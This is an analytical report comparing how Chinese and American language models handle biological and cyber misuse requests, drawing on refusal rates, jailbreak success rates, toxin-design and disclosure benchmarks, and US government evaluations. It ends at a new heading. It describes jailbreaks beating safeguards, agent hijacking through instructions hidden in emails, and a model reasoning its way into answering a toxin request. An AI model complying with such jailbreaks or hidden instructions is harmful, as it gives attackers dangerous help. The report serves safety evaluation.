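The figures help explain how Amodei could have seen "no blocks" in a model that answered most harmful questions safely. Without its classifier, R1 declined only 5.6% of DeepSeek's direct questions. Most of its safe answers engaged with the question and added a warning, which DeepSeek preferred to a flat refusal. This approach is sensible for questions about gambling or a family quarrel, but it works less well for hard-to-find information about bioweapons, which may be harmful even with a warning. If Anthropic tested R1 or a similar model, it would have seen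 a low refusal rate.

DeepSeek published less about safety for its next major model. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek, 2026), the technical report on the V4 preview, has no safety section. It covers tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding, long documents and Chinese writing, among other things, but its chapters on evaluation and training mention neither biological misuse nor a classifier on the hosted service. The data filtering it describes removed machine-generated web pages, not hazardous science. When DeepSeek collected long documents for training, it gave priority to scientific papers and technical reports, a few of which may be the sort of material that safety filtering of pretraining data is meant to exclude.

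Because there is no safety section, outsiders have to find out for themselves whether DeepSeek did any safety work on V4.

### No blocks and weak blocks

*Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes tests of V4 Pro run through DeepSeek's own API in May 2026. The model refused every direct harmful request but answered 98–100% of harmful requests when jailbroken. The requests covered fields including biological weapons.

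V4 Pro has blocks that fail under attack, whereas Amodei described a model with no blocks. Both kinds of model would have an attack success rate close to 100%, so to interpret the rate, a reader also needs to know how the model responds to direct requests. Cisco gave its headline figure for R1 without that information.

The difference between weak blocks and no blocks matters most for people who are not very determined. A model with no blocks will help anyone who asks, including people who are acting on impulse or haven't thought of looking for a jailbreak. Weak blocks turn some of those people away. They can also help a host, since trying to get round a refusal is some evidence of bad intent, and the host can suspend the user's account. But an attacker with a working jailbreak will get much the same help from either model.

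Ordinary refusal training would make a model that has no blocks much safer. DeepSeek seems to have already done this for V4 Pro, so its next step is the harder job of making refusals hold up under attack, or of catching harmful requests on its hosted service that the model fails to refuse.

DeepSeek's R1 paper suggested that the company already had a way to do the second of these, since its classifier cut R1's rate of unsafe answers under jailbreak from 85.9% to 4.3%. If the same classifier had been working on the API in May 2026, V4 Pro should have done much better. DeepSeek may use the classifier only in its chatbot, or may have dropped it. The classifier may also have been good at catching the jailbreaks in DeepSeek's own collection but poor at catching others. Whichever explanation is right, the 4.3% figure is a poor guide to how well DeepSeek's hosted service protects its newer models.

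There was probably some progress between the model Amodei described in early 2025 and V4 Pro, which refused every direct request, but the two tests are hard to compare because they used different kinds of questions. FAR.AI made plainly harmful requests, while Anthropic asked for information that is hard to find. Questions like Anthropic's can look like ordinary science, which makes them harder for a model to recognise as dangerous. Testing V4 Pro on Anthropic's questions would give a fairer comparison, but Anthropic has not published them.

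## How Kimi, GLM and Qwen compare with American models

DeepSeek's results alone can't show whether weak safeguards are specific to one company, common among Chinese companies or common to language models generally. Several groups have run the same biological requests on Chinese and American models. Anthropic's models and some of OpenAI's had the strongest refusals, and the Chinese models usually did much worse. But on one large test, Google's Gemini models and OpenAI's open-weight model produced more worrying output than any Chinese model.

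### GLM-5.2 and dual-use tasks

GLM-5.2 refused none of the biology or offensive cyber tasks in SaferAI's August 2026 evaluation. The Next Web describes the biology tasks as dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge serves both ordinary research and misuse. The cyber tasks, being offensive, were closer to plainly harmful requests.

The zero for biology is less damning than the zero for cyber, because a model that never refuses a dual-use question may only be giving answers a university lecturer would give, while never refusing a plainly harmful request is a failure. The severity of the biology result depends on how close the questions came to weapons work, and The Next Web gives no examples. It also omits the number of tasks. It does not say how the model was accessed, so the result may not apply to Z.ai's own hosted service.

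Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many of the cyber tasks that SaferAI could not finish that part of the evaluation. The sharpest reported contrast between the two models is therefore in hacking. SaferAI could still compare their biological ability, so Claude presumably answered a fair number of the biology tasks. CAISI's evidence on biology is more direct. It found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

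### How much detail the models give away

In *BioDisclose*, Zhu, Liu and Gu (2026) measured both whether a model refused and how much its answer disclosed. They wrote 24 scenarios in which someone wants to misuse biomedical research, and worded each in 20 ways that disguise the purpose, making 480 prompts. They sent every prompt to five models through the developers' official APIs, so the results reflect the effects of any classifiers the developers run there. A program then placed each answer on a four-level scale.

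| Level | What the answer contains |
|---|---|
| 0, refusal | No relevant technical information |
| 1, conceptual | General principles, but nothing a user could carry out |
| 2, detailed | Some relevant materials, conditions or steps, but not the whole procedure |
| 3, executable | A connected procedure with the main materials, steps and conditions |

If a model begins with a refusal but then gives the details, the answer's level depends on those details. Simply counting refusals would misclassify such an answer as safe.

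| Model | Refused or blocked (level 0) | Detailed or executable (levels 2 and 3) | Executable only (level 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 35.0% | 64.0% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43.1% | 49.2% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 36.7% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.5% | 21.5% | 0.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.6% | 9.2% | 0.2% |

Both Chinese models did worse than all three American ones. The difference is largest for complete procedures, which DeepSeek gave 28% of the time and Qwen 19%, compared with 10% for the American models combined. Qwen gave details more often than DeepSeek, but complete procedures less often.

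The American models also differed widely from one another, so knowing that a model was American was not enough to predict its score well. Gemini gave detailed answers four times as often as Claude, and its rate was closer to DeepSeek's than to GPT-5.6 Sol's.

To assign Level 3, the program looked for signs of detail such as quantities, equipment and ordered steps, but it did not check whether any of them were right. A fluent but useless procedure would still count as executable. Many of the scenarios also have little to do with weapons, since the six fields include human gene editing, animal research and the handling of human tissue samples. The models gave detailed answers most often on laboratory safety, which includes attempts to get round containment rules, at an average rate of 51.5%.

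All 480 prompts were disguised, so these figures are attack success rates and don't measure how the models respond to direct requests. Zhu and colleagues used fixed wordings and did not adapt them when a model refused, so a persistent attacker would probably do better against every model in the table. The 480 prompts are also variations on only 24 scenarios, which makes the effective sample smaller.

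### Why refusal rates can mislead

A model can comply with a dangerous request and still produce nothing dangerous. Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026), most of them at Peking University, tested this in *A Blind Spot in Alignment* by asking models to design toxic proteins. A model writes a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid, and a reader can't tell by looking whether the string describes a working toxin. Even the best language model the team tried as a grader caught only 17.5% of the sequences that specialised software flagged.

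Their benchmark, SPIKE-Bench, has 631 prompts. Each describes what a known toxin does and asks for a protein with that function, without naming a database entry that the model might have memorised. Quan and colleagues sent each prompt once to 32 models and put the answers through three filters:

1. The model has to comply with the request.
2. The answer has to contain a protein that looks biologically plausible to prediction software.
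3. Another program has to predict that the protein is toxic.

The functional harmfulness rate is the share of the 631 prompts for which the answer passes all three. It ranged from 0% to 50.7%, and the median model scored 11.4%.

| Model | Developer's country | Weights public | Refused | Functional harmfulness rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | United States | No | 6.7% | 50.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | United States | Yes | 2.7% | 43.3% |
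| Gemini 3.1 Pro | United States | No | 22.2% | 31.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | China | Yes | 0.0% | 24.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | United States | No | 42.3% | 24.1% |
| Kimi K2 | China | Yes | 0.2% | 22.7% |
| GLM-4.6 | China | Yes | 13.3% | 21.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | United States | Yes | 0.0% | 12.7% |
| Qwen3 30B | China | Yes | 4.4% | 11.6% |
| GPT-5 | United States | No | 97.5% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | United States | No | 100.0% | 0.0% |

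GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3 had almost the same functional harmfulness rates, although GPT-5.2 refused 42.3% of the requests and DeepSeek-V3 refused none. A larger share of GPT-5.2's answers passed the other filters, which offset its refusals. Across all 32 models, the correlation between refusals and functional harmfulness was −0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Ten models refused nothing, but their functional harmfulness rates varied from 0% to 24.4%, mostly because the weaker ones could not write a plausible protein.

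Models that refused nearly every request were safe on this test. Five refused more than 90% of the requests, and none of them had a functional harmfulness rate above 1.1%. Among the other 27, models that refused more tended to have higher harmfulness rates. More capable models refused somewhat more often, but they also did more with the requests they accepted. A refusal rate of 10% or 40% is therefore little guide to a model's risk unless the tester also measures its ability.

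The five models with the highest functional harmfulness rates were all American. However, Quan and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.6 rather than the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, so this result doesn't show that current Chinese models are safer. Newer models with the same refusal rates and more biological skill would probably have higher harmfulness rates. No Chinese model refused more than 13.3% of requests, while the five models that refused more than 90% came from just two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI.

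Quan and colleagues made none of these proteins, and they describe the functional harmfulness rate as a screening signal rather than a measure of proven harm. A sequence that passes all three filters might not work in a living body, and a user would still have to produce and deliver it. Among models with a functional harmfulness rate of at least 1%, the toxicity filter typically passed about 95% of the sequences as toxic, so most of the differences between models came from the earlier filters.

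The written reasoning of gpt-oss-120b suggests one way refusals fail. In one example, the reasoning included safety concerns about the request but wrongly concluded that it was acceptable, and the model then answered it. The requests read like ordinary protein engineering, so training a model to look for harmful language helps little.

### Jailbreaks of Kimi and GLM

The security company Mindgard jailbroke two Moonshot models, Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm, in July 2026. According to Mint, citing a BBC report, the models then discussed biological weapons and assassinations and went on to offer recommendations and further ideas. Mindgard did not establish whether any of the information would work. Moonshot told the BBC that it was conducting an internal review and discussing the findings with Mindgard, and that it welcomed third-party testing.

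Mint's account includes no attack success rate and no comparison with other models. It shows that at least one jailbreak worked on each model, but testers have jailbroken almost every model they have tried. A model that offers ideas unprompted is more worrying than one that only answers questions, because the user doesn't have to know what to ask, though wrong ideas could just as easily waste an attacker's time. *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026), from Shanghai AI Lab, found that all 14 Chinese and American models it covered were vulnerable to biological jailbreaks. In its tests, Claude models resisted best, and two DeepSeek models and Kimi K2.6 failed on every task in the more specialised of the two test sets.

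In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of GLM-5.3, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). It reported that attackers using simple techniques could get past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks did not succeed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The assessment is about hacking, so these rates are not evidence of how GLM-5.3 handles biological requests. The strength of a model's refusals can vary by field, depending on what its developer trained it to refuse.

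Anthropic competes with Z.ai and keeps its own models closed, so it benefits when customers and governments see open-weight rivals as dangerous. It also chose the attacks, and a company can more easily fix its own model against attacks it already knows. Independent tests support part of its account. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks it set, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

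In Anthropic's tests, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as released and without an attack refused about as often as Anthropic's own models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. The refusal rate fell to 6% only after Anthropic tampered with a copy. The result for the released model is hard to reconcile with Irregular's finding of no refusals at all, unless the two groups made different kinds of requests. CAISI saw such a difference in GLM-5.2, which refused most openly malicious cyber requests but never refused to carry out a long technical task that served the same purpose. Z.ai may have taught its models to recognise harmful wording better than harmful tasks, and Quan and colleagues suspect the same of most models in biology.

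### Is the weakness Chinese?

Jailbreak resistance varies too much among Chinese developers for nationality to fully explain it. *The Chinese AI Surge* (Kerravala, November 2025) reported tests by Holistic AI, a San Francisco company, that used about 300 prompts per model. MiniMax M2, a Chinese open-weight model, and Claude 4.5 both resisted 100% of jailbreak attempts, and GPT-4.5 resisted 97%. A DeepSeek model resisted 87%, but Kimi K2 resisted only 42%. Two Qwen models, both from Alibaba, resisted 84% and 32%.

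The prompts covered harmful and unethical subjects in general, so MiniMax M2 might do worse on biology. Holistic AI also sells tools for managing AI models, and Kerravala ends by recommending these tools to companies that want to use Chinese models. But wanting to sell them would not explain why one Chinese model matched Claude while another resisted fewer than half of the attacks.

American models vary as well. The Next Web reports that FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which each work on many different harmful requests, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The count depends partly on how long the testers kept looking, so it can't be used to rank these models against Kimi or GLM. The finding does show that two large American companies with closed models had not eliminated universal jailbreaks by the summer of 2026.

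Development in China, open release and low spending on safety could each explain the weak results, and their effects are hard to separate because the best-known Chinese models have all three. The remedy depends on the cause. If the cause is development in China, pressure on Chinese developers might help. If it is open release, the same pressure should apply to OpenAI, Meta and Google when they publish weights. If it is low spending, money or technical help might be enough.

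A developer's nationality could weaken its models' refusals only indirectly, through rules, customers or public pressure. According to The Next Web's summary, Graham Webster of Stanford notes that Chinese rules are aimed more at political content and social stability than at catastrophic biological or cyber misuse. A Chinese developer with limited time for testing might therefore spend most of it on political answers. This explanation fits the BioDisclose results, but it does not account for MiniMax M2, which is subject to the same rules, or the Gemini models, which are not.

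The closest thing to a controlled comparison of open-weight and closed models is between OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5, both released in August 2025. On SPIKE-Bench, the open-weight gpt-oss-120b refused 2.7% of requests and the closed GPT-5 refused 97.5%. Neither nationality nor the company's overall wealth can explain the difference, because the same American company made both models. Quan and colleagues ran gpt-oss-120b on their own machines and reached GPT-5 through OpenAI's API, where OpenAI can add classifiers. The two models were also trained differently, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap is due to the classifiers.

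Keeping a model closed does not guarantee a high refusal rate. The closed models GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash refused 0.3% and 6.7% of the same requests. The developer of a closed model can, however, patch a reported jailbreak for every user.

In BioDisclose, hosted classifiers may account for part of the gap in detailed answers between GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek, but not all of it. OpenAI's service blocked 93 of the 480 prompts before GPT-5.6 Sol could answer. If the model had instead answered all 93 in detail, its rate of detailed answers would have risen from 21.5% to about 41%, still below DeepSeek's 49.2%. The actual rate without blocks would probably be lower, since the model might have refused some of the 93 itself.

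DeepSeek and Alibaba could also have run classifiers on the APIs that Zhu and colleagues used. Alibaba sold several earlier Max models only as hosted services, and if it did the same with Qwen 3.7 Max, the worst result in BioDisclose came from a closed model. CAISI's comparison of biological refusals is less useful for telling the explanations apart, because CAISI ran the Chinese models without added classifiers but left the American models' classifiers on.

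**Spending on safety.** Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, according to CAISI, which is little for a company that trains frontier models. It published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. It delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks, which left little time to fix a finished model. During the delay, it gave access only to selected security partners under a tiered scheme, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

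But a shortage of money can't be the only explanation. By July 2026, investors valued Z.ai at $65 billion, so it could probably have raised enough for a serious biology team. Google is far richer than MiniMax or Moonshot, but its Gemini models still did poorly on both biological benchmarks. No comparable public figures exist for each developer's spending on biological safeguards, so outsiders can't test this explanation directly.

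A company's safety priorities seem to matter more than its budget. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 98.3% of the SPIKE-Bench requests, its successor Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 5.2%, and the later Claude Opus 4.5 refused all of them. Anthropic was an American company with closed models throughout, and a collapse in its safety budget is unlikely to explain the drop between the first two. Anthropic more likely changed its training or its policy on such requests, perhaps to reduce needless refusals, and then added stronger protection as its models became more capable.

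Effective protection for hosted models may also be fairly cheap. Quan and colleagues built a small classifier, BioSafe-Guard, by further training an existing model of biomedical text. It screens requests before they reach the main model, and it cut the functional harmfulness rate to 0.5% or less for all 32 models. General-purpose safety filters mostly did badly at this. BioSafe-Guard might work less well against someone who rewords requests to get past it. A university team built it, so cost should not be an obstacle for Alibaba or Moonshot.

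The differences therefore seem to come mainly from the priorities of individual developers. More Chinese than American developers seem to have given biological safeguards a low priority, which is why the two countries' averages differ. A Chinese company that wanted to match Claude's refusals could probably get much closer within a few months on its own service, though not on copies that people have already downloaded.

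### The cost of refusing too much

None of these tests gives a model credit for answering a legitimate biologist's question. A model that refused every question containing the word "protein" would get a perfect refusal score on SPIKE-Bench but be useless in a laboratory. Over-refusal, which means declining requests that are harmless or have a good purpose, is a particular problem in biology because defensive research uses much of the same knowledge as an attack. Vaccine developers have to understand how pathogens cause disease. Researchers have also turned animal venoms into approved medicines, so some scientists have good reasons to ask for modified toxins.

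Claude Opus 4.6 refused all 631 SPIKE-Bench requests. This may be the right policy for an anonymous user, but it would also turn away a pharmacologist with the same question. A fair test would also count refusals of matched requests from legitimate work. BioDisclose includes a limited check of this kind, a test of ordinary biomedical ability on which all five models scored between 85% and 100%. Claude's low disclosure rate therefore did not come from refusing to discuss biology at all.

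Because attackers are rare, even an accurate classifier blocks many more legitimate questions than malicious ones. Suppose one in 10,000 sensitive biology questions comes from someone with bad intentions, and a classifier blocks 95% of those questions and 2% of legitimate ones. Out of a million questions, it would block 95 of the 100 malicious ones and about 20,000 legitimate ones, or roughly 210 legitimate questions for each malicious one. These numbers are invented, but the problem remains for any realistic share of attackers.

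Blocking 210 honest questions is worthwhile if it stops a serious attempt to build a weapon, but not if the answer was in a textbook. It therefore makes sense for developers to focus refusals on the questions that would help an attacker most, and to let verified researchers ask more. Z.ai's early access for security partners applies a version of this approach to hacking, and a developer could offer vetted biologists something similar on a hosted service.

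A biologist whose questions Claude keeps refusing can switch to GLM or Kimi and get an answer, possibly on a private server that no developer monitors. If enough biologists switch, strict refusals at one company will move legitimate biology work to models with weaker safeguards, and the developers of those models will gain customers by keeping those safeguards weak.

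## What US government evaluators have tested

Based on public accounts, the US government has published only one test of whether Chinese models refuse biological requests. In that test, part of CAISI's July 2026 assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the model answered sensitive biological questions much more often than American models did. CAISI's best-known safety figure, that a DeepSeek model responded to 94% of malicious requests, comes from an earlier test that seems to have covered hacking and scams.

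| Chinese models | Report published | How evaluators ran them | Misuse requests | Biological refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528, V3.1 | 30 September 2025 | Downloaded weights | Hacking and scams, by outside accounts | No sign of any test |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 12 December 2025 | Same methods as for DeepSeek | None | Not tested |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 May 2026 | Weights on cloud servers | None | Not tested |
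| GLM-5.2, with DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 for comparison | 17 July 2026 | Weights on CAISI's own cloud servers | Hacking and biology | Tested |
| Kimi K3 (with UK AISI) | 23 July 2026 | Probably a hosted version | Hacking | Not tested |
| GLM-5.3 | After mid-August 2026 | Not reported | Not reported | No sign of any test |

### CAISI's mandate

The Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan directs CAISI to study frontier models from China and publish evaluations of them. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI must also assess the capabilities of American and "adversary" systems, the adoption of foreign models and the state of international competition. It must also look for security vulnerabilities and foreign influence that come from using an adversary's AI.

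Most of that list concerns who is ahead or what might happen to Americans who use Chinese models. In biological misuse, the user is the attacker, and the victims may never have used a model. Elsewhere, the plan names biological weapons among the national security risks that the government should look for in frontier models, so CAISI has the authority to test for them. But CAISI also has to cover cost, adoption and censorship on a small budget, and most of its reports don't address whether models refuse harmful biological requests.

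### The 94% figure

For its first report, CAISI compared DeepSeek's R1, the updated R1-0528 and V3.1 with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. NIST calls R1-0528 DeepSeek's most secure model, so the other two presumably did no better.

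NIST's summary does not list the subjects of the requests, but two accounts of CAISI's findings name some. In Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a former State Department official describes requests for help with hacking and online scams, including hijacking webcams and running romance-investment frauds. One DeepSeek model complied with all of these requests. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study* lists phishing, malware and "other restricted uses".

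The 94% figure is very probably for hacking and fraud. The other uses could include biology, but a DeepSeek model helping with biological weapons would have been the most alarming result in the report, and neither account mentions it, nor does NIST's own summary.

It also doesn't reliably predict how a model will handle biology requests, because a model can refuse most harmful requests in one field and few in another. TechRepublic reports that the American models complied with 5–12% of the jailbroken requests. If the open-weight gpt-oss was among them, it refused at least 88% of requests about hacking and fraud, whereas gpt-oss-120b refused 2.7% on SPIKE-Bench, the toxin-design test.

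According to TechRepublic, CAISI ran the weights locally, which is possible only for the open-weight models because OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the weights of GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. The DeepSeek models' only safeguard was therefore their training to refuse, while the closed American models may also have had classifiers. This makes the comparison fair for judging what a criminal could get from each model, but less fair for judging how well DeepSeek, OpenAI and Anthropic train their models to refuse.

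NIST's summary doesn't include a rate for the same requests without a jailbreak, so readers can't tell whether R1-0528 had weak safeguards or almost none. Cisco's test of R1 has the same limitation. The 94% figure is believable, since it falls between Cisco's figure for R1 and DeepSeek's own figure for R1 without its classifier.

NIST also reported that agents based on R1-0528 were 12 times more likely than American frontier models to be hijacked. An attacker hijacks an agent by hiding instructions in material it reads while working for its user, such as an email. This harms the agent's own user and has little to do with biological misuse. The hijacking result is easy to confuse with the jailbreak result, partly because 94% is also about 12 times 8%.

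### Two reports without a misuse test

CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, when it was the most capable Chinese model. The tests covered hacking, software engineering, scientific knowledge and mathematics. CAISI also asked politically sensitive questions in English, Chinese, Spanish and Arabic, and found that the model went along with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. CAISI did not test how the model handled requests for help with a weapon.

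There was reason to look, since Holistic AI's tests had found the closely related Kimi K2 easy to jailbreak.

The DeepSeek V4 Pro report followed on 1 May 2026, eight days after DeepSeek released the preview. CAISI ran the weights on cloud servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings and checked the set-up by reproducing DeepSeek's own score on a science test. It then measured cost and ability, and the eight-month lag comes from the ability results. CAISI did not test safeguards, and DeepSeek's technical report had no safety section, so neither report shows whether V4 Pro would refuse any requests.

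### The biology test of GLM-5.2

CAISI (2026) completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July and published it on 17 July, a month after the weights came out. CAISI wrote its own sensitive biological questions for the assessment and has kept them private. A language model graded whether each answer fully complied with the request. To measure detail, CAISI also listed relevant keywords for each question and calculated the share that appeared in the answer.

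GLM-5.2 complied more often than the American models and gave more detail, whether or not CAISI used a jailbreak. It still answered less often than DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, the other Chinese models in the safeguards tests. CAISI shows the rates in charts, but its text gives only the direction of each difference, and its strongest description of the gap between GLM-5.2 and the American models is "much higher".

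CAISI found GLM-5.2 moderately robust to public jailbreaks in both hacking and biology, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. This is reassuring for hacking, because the model also refused most of the openly malicious requests that CAISI made without a jailbreak. The robustness matters much less in biology, since an attacker has little need for a jailbreak if the model already answers many sensitive questions.

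How serious the biology result is depends on the questions asked. Each of the 30 requests in CAISI's cyber set clearly states a malicious or unauthorised purpose. CAISI describes the biological questions only as "sensitive" and does not say how many there were or whether any stated a harmful purpose.

CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 answered sensitive biological questions even more readily than GLM-5.2, whereas FAR.AI found that V4 Pro refused every direct harmful request. The wording of the questions may also explain this apparent conflict. Both results could be right if DeepSeek's model refuses openly harmful requests but answers dangerous questions phrased in scientific language. The test setups also differed, as FAR.AI used DeepSeek's API and CAISI ran the weights itself.

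CAISI did not check whether any of the answers were correct. An answer with the right keywords could still contain a mistake that ruins the experiment, so the test measures willingness to help, not uplift. GLM-5.2's answers are unlikely to have been mostly nonsense, since the model scored more than twice as high as expert virologists in Reflection's run of the Virology Capabilities Test. But no published test measures both how often GLM-5.2 answers dangerous questions and how often those answers are correct.

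CAISI's most revealing cyber test also has no biological counterpart. In that test, GLM-5.2 worked as an agent through ten long exploit-development tasks without refusing. A model that refuses a question about a pathogen might likewise agree to a long design task with the same purpose.

#### The comparison with American models

CAISI ran GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 the way someone with a downloaded copy would. It ran GPT-5.5 and three versions of Claude Opus as the public gets them, with classifiers on. As with the 94% result, the comparison shows what an attacker can get from each model, but not how well each developer trains its models to refuse.

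For its capability tests, CAISI used versions of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the classifiers switched off. If it had also asked those versions the biological questions, it probably could have shown how much of the gap comes from training and how much from the classifiers.

The safeguards tests also left out American open-weight models, so the result can't show whether the Chinese models answer more biological questions because they are Chinese or because they are open. CAISI could have included OpenAI's gpt-oss, which had been public for almost a year and was in CAISI's 2025 DeepSeek report. gpt-oss-120b rarely refused on SPIKE-Bench, so it might well have behaved more like GLM-5.2 than like Claude.

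CAISI tested a copy of GLM-5.2 downloaded from Hugging Face, and warns that Z.ai's API might give different results. It did not test copies with their safeguards removed. CAISI notes that its results are therefore a lower bound on how easily people can misuse the model's abilities.

Keeping the questions private is sensible because attackers could learn from a published list what is worth asking, and developers could train their models on it. Publishing the number of questions and the broad types of request would carry neither risk, and CAISI already publishes both for hacking.

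### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested Kimi K3 and published their results on 23 July 2026. That was a week after the model's launch and four days before Moonshot released the weights, so they probably used a hosted version. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that the hosting set-up limited the evaluators to a selective set of cyber tests.

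K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but much worse than the best American models. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the offensive work. The two institutes ran the closed American models with their classifiers off to measure ability, so the tests do not show how K3's safeguards compare with those of other models.

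An assessment is more useful before a model's weights are released, because the developer can still act on it. The four days left before K3's weights came out would have been enough to delay the release but probably not to retrain the model. The assessment did not cover biology, and UK AISI and CAISI had not added it when they updated the page on 12 August. By then, Mindgard, a private company, had reported that a version of K3 would discuss biological weapons when jailbroken.

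British testing does not fill the gap in biological evaluations. According to Just Security, K3 was the first Chinese model to receive a standalone assessment from UK AISI. That assessment was about hacking, as was UK AISI's wider public comparison of open-weight models that summer.

Less is public about GLM-5.3. NIST called it the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far and put it about four months behind leading American systems, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The report mentions no NIST finding on biological refusals. GLM-5.2 therefore remains the newest Chinese model with a known US government result on biology, although Z.ai has replaced it and Moonshot and Tencent have since released stronger models.

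### Tests the government has not published

The government has tested more than it has published. A former official who led AI diplomacy at the State Department described in Just Security seeing CAISI test DeepSeek's R1 within a week of the model's release in January 2025. According to the official, the results then "languish[ed] internally for months" while the Commerce Department's leadership failed to decide what to do with them. CAISI published its first report on DeepSeek about eight months after R1's release.

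The former official does not say what the early test covered. If it included biology, the government had relevant evidence around the time Amodei claimed that a DeepSeek model had no blocks on bioweapons information, and could have confirmed or corrected his claim. It is also unclear whether any of the early results went into the September report. Just Security is the only source for the delay, but its account comes from someone in a position to see it, and the late publication date is consistent with it.

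CAISI published much faster after that. It took five weeks to publish on Kimi K2 Thinking, about a month on GLM-5.2, eight days on V4 Pro and a week on Kimi K3. The V4 Pro and K3 reports don't cover biology. This might be because biological questions need specialists to write them and must be handled carefully. However, CAISI already had a finished set by early July, before K3 came out on 16 July.

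There may be good reasons to withhold some biological results, since a detailed account of which model helps most with which step would be useful to an attacker. But an attacker would learn very little from an overall refusal rate, and CAISI has already plotted such rates for GLM-5.2. If it has the same figures for K3 or GLM-5.3, it could publish them with about as little risk.

### Money and control

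According to Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, CAISI receives about $10 million a year, much less than its British counterpart. A Just Security article says CAISI is underfunded even for its current tasks and that $60 million a year would pay for regular evaluations of Chinese models along with its other work.

One of the centre's directors lasted only days in April 2026, and the next resigned after a few months. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and Head Topics reports that it stopped publishing its regular assessments around August. The pause can't have begun much earlier, because NIST commented on Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which must have been after the model launched on 14 August.

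In October, the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relays a report by The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. CNA cites a White House official who said that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leadership closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI. Head Topics describes critics who fear that officials might alter or mute findings to suit the AI industry.

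### Political framing

NIST announced the 2025 DeepSeek results with a statement from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who called the report an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) attributed the word "adversary" to the report itself. In Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), a supporter of the findings said they confirmed "what people have long warned" about Chinese models.

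A reader in Beijing could reasonably be suspicious of an evaluator whose minister talks like this, especially since the mandate calls for published evaluations of Chinese models and these reports include American models mainly as baselines. The tests also don't fully support Lutnick's conclusion. A DeepSeek model that helps with scams when jailbroken endangers the people being scammed, but that alone does not make it dangerous for an American company to rely on.

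CAISI's results show little sign of distortion. They include findings favourable to Chinese models, which an agency bent on making those models look bad would probably have left out. In 2025, CAISI found that a comparable American model cost 35% less to use than DeepSeek's best, but in 2026 it found that V4 Pro was cheaper than its closest American rival on five of seven tests. It also reported that none of the public hijacking attacks it tried worked on GLM-5.2, and that the model refused most malicious cyber requests. CAISI published the V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 reports after April 2026, when, according to CNA, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre.

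CAISI chose its tests for V4 Pro in advance, which partly addresses the concern about cherry-picking. CAISI could still be selective about which subjects it tests, and politics could most easily affect that choice.

Advocates have sometimes been less careful than CAISI. A Just Security article calls Chinese safeguards "consistently weak", citing the 2025 DeepSeek result, but by the time it appeared, CAISI had found GLM-5.2's safeguards and security "mixed". The article also omits a result that would have made a stronger case on biology, where every Chinese model in CAISI's test answered more sensitive questions than the American models did.

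The centre's newest public test is on chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 realistic questions with both good and bad uses that the American company Scale AI developed with the centre. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, measuring whether their answers were correct, whether they recognised the risk, and whether they answered anyway. The models were right about half the time, and they usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dual-use. A similar biology test comparing Chinese and American open-weight models would supply most of what is missing from the GLM-5.2 result.

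## What happens to safeguards once weights are public

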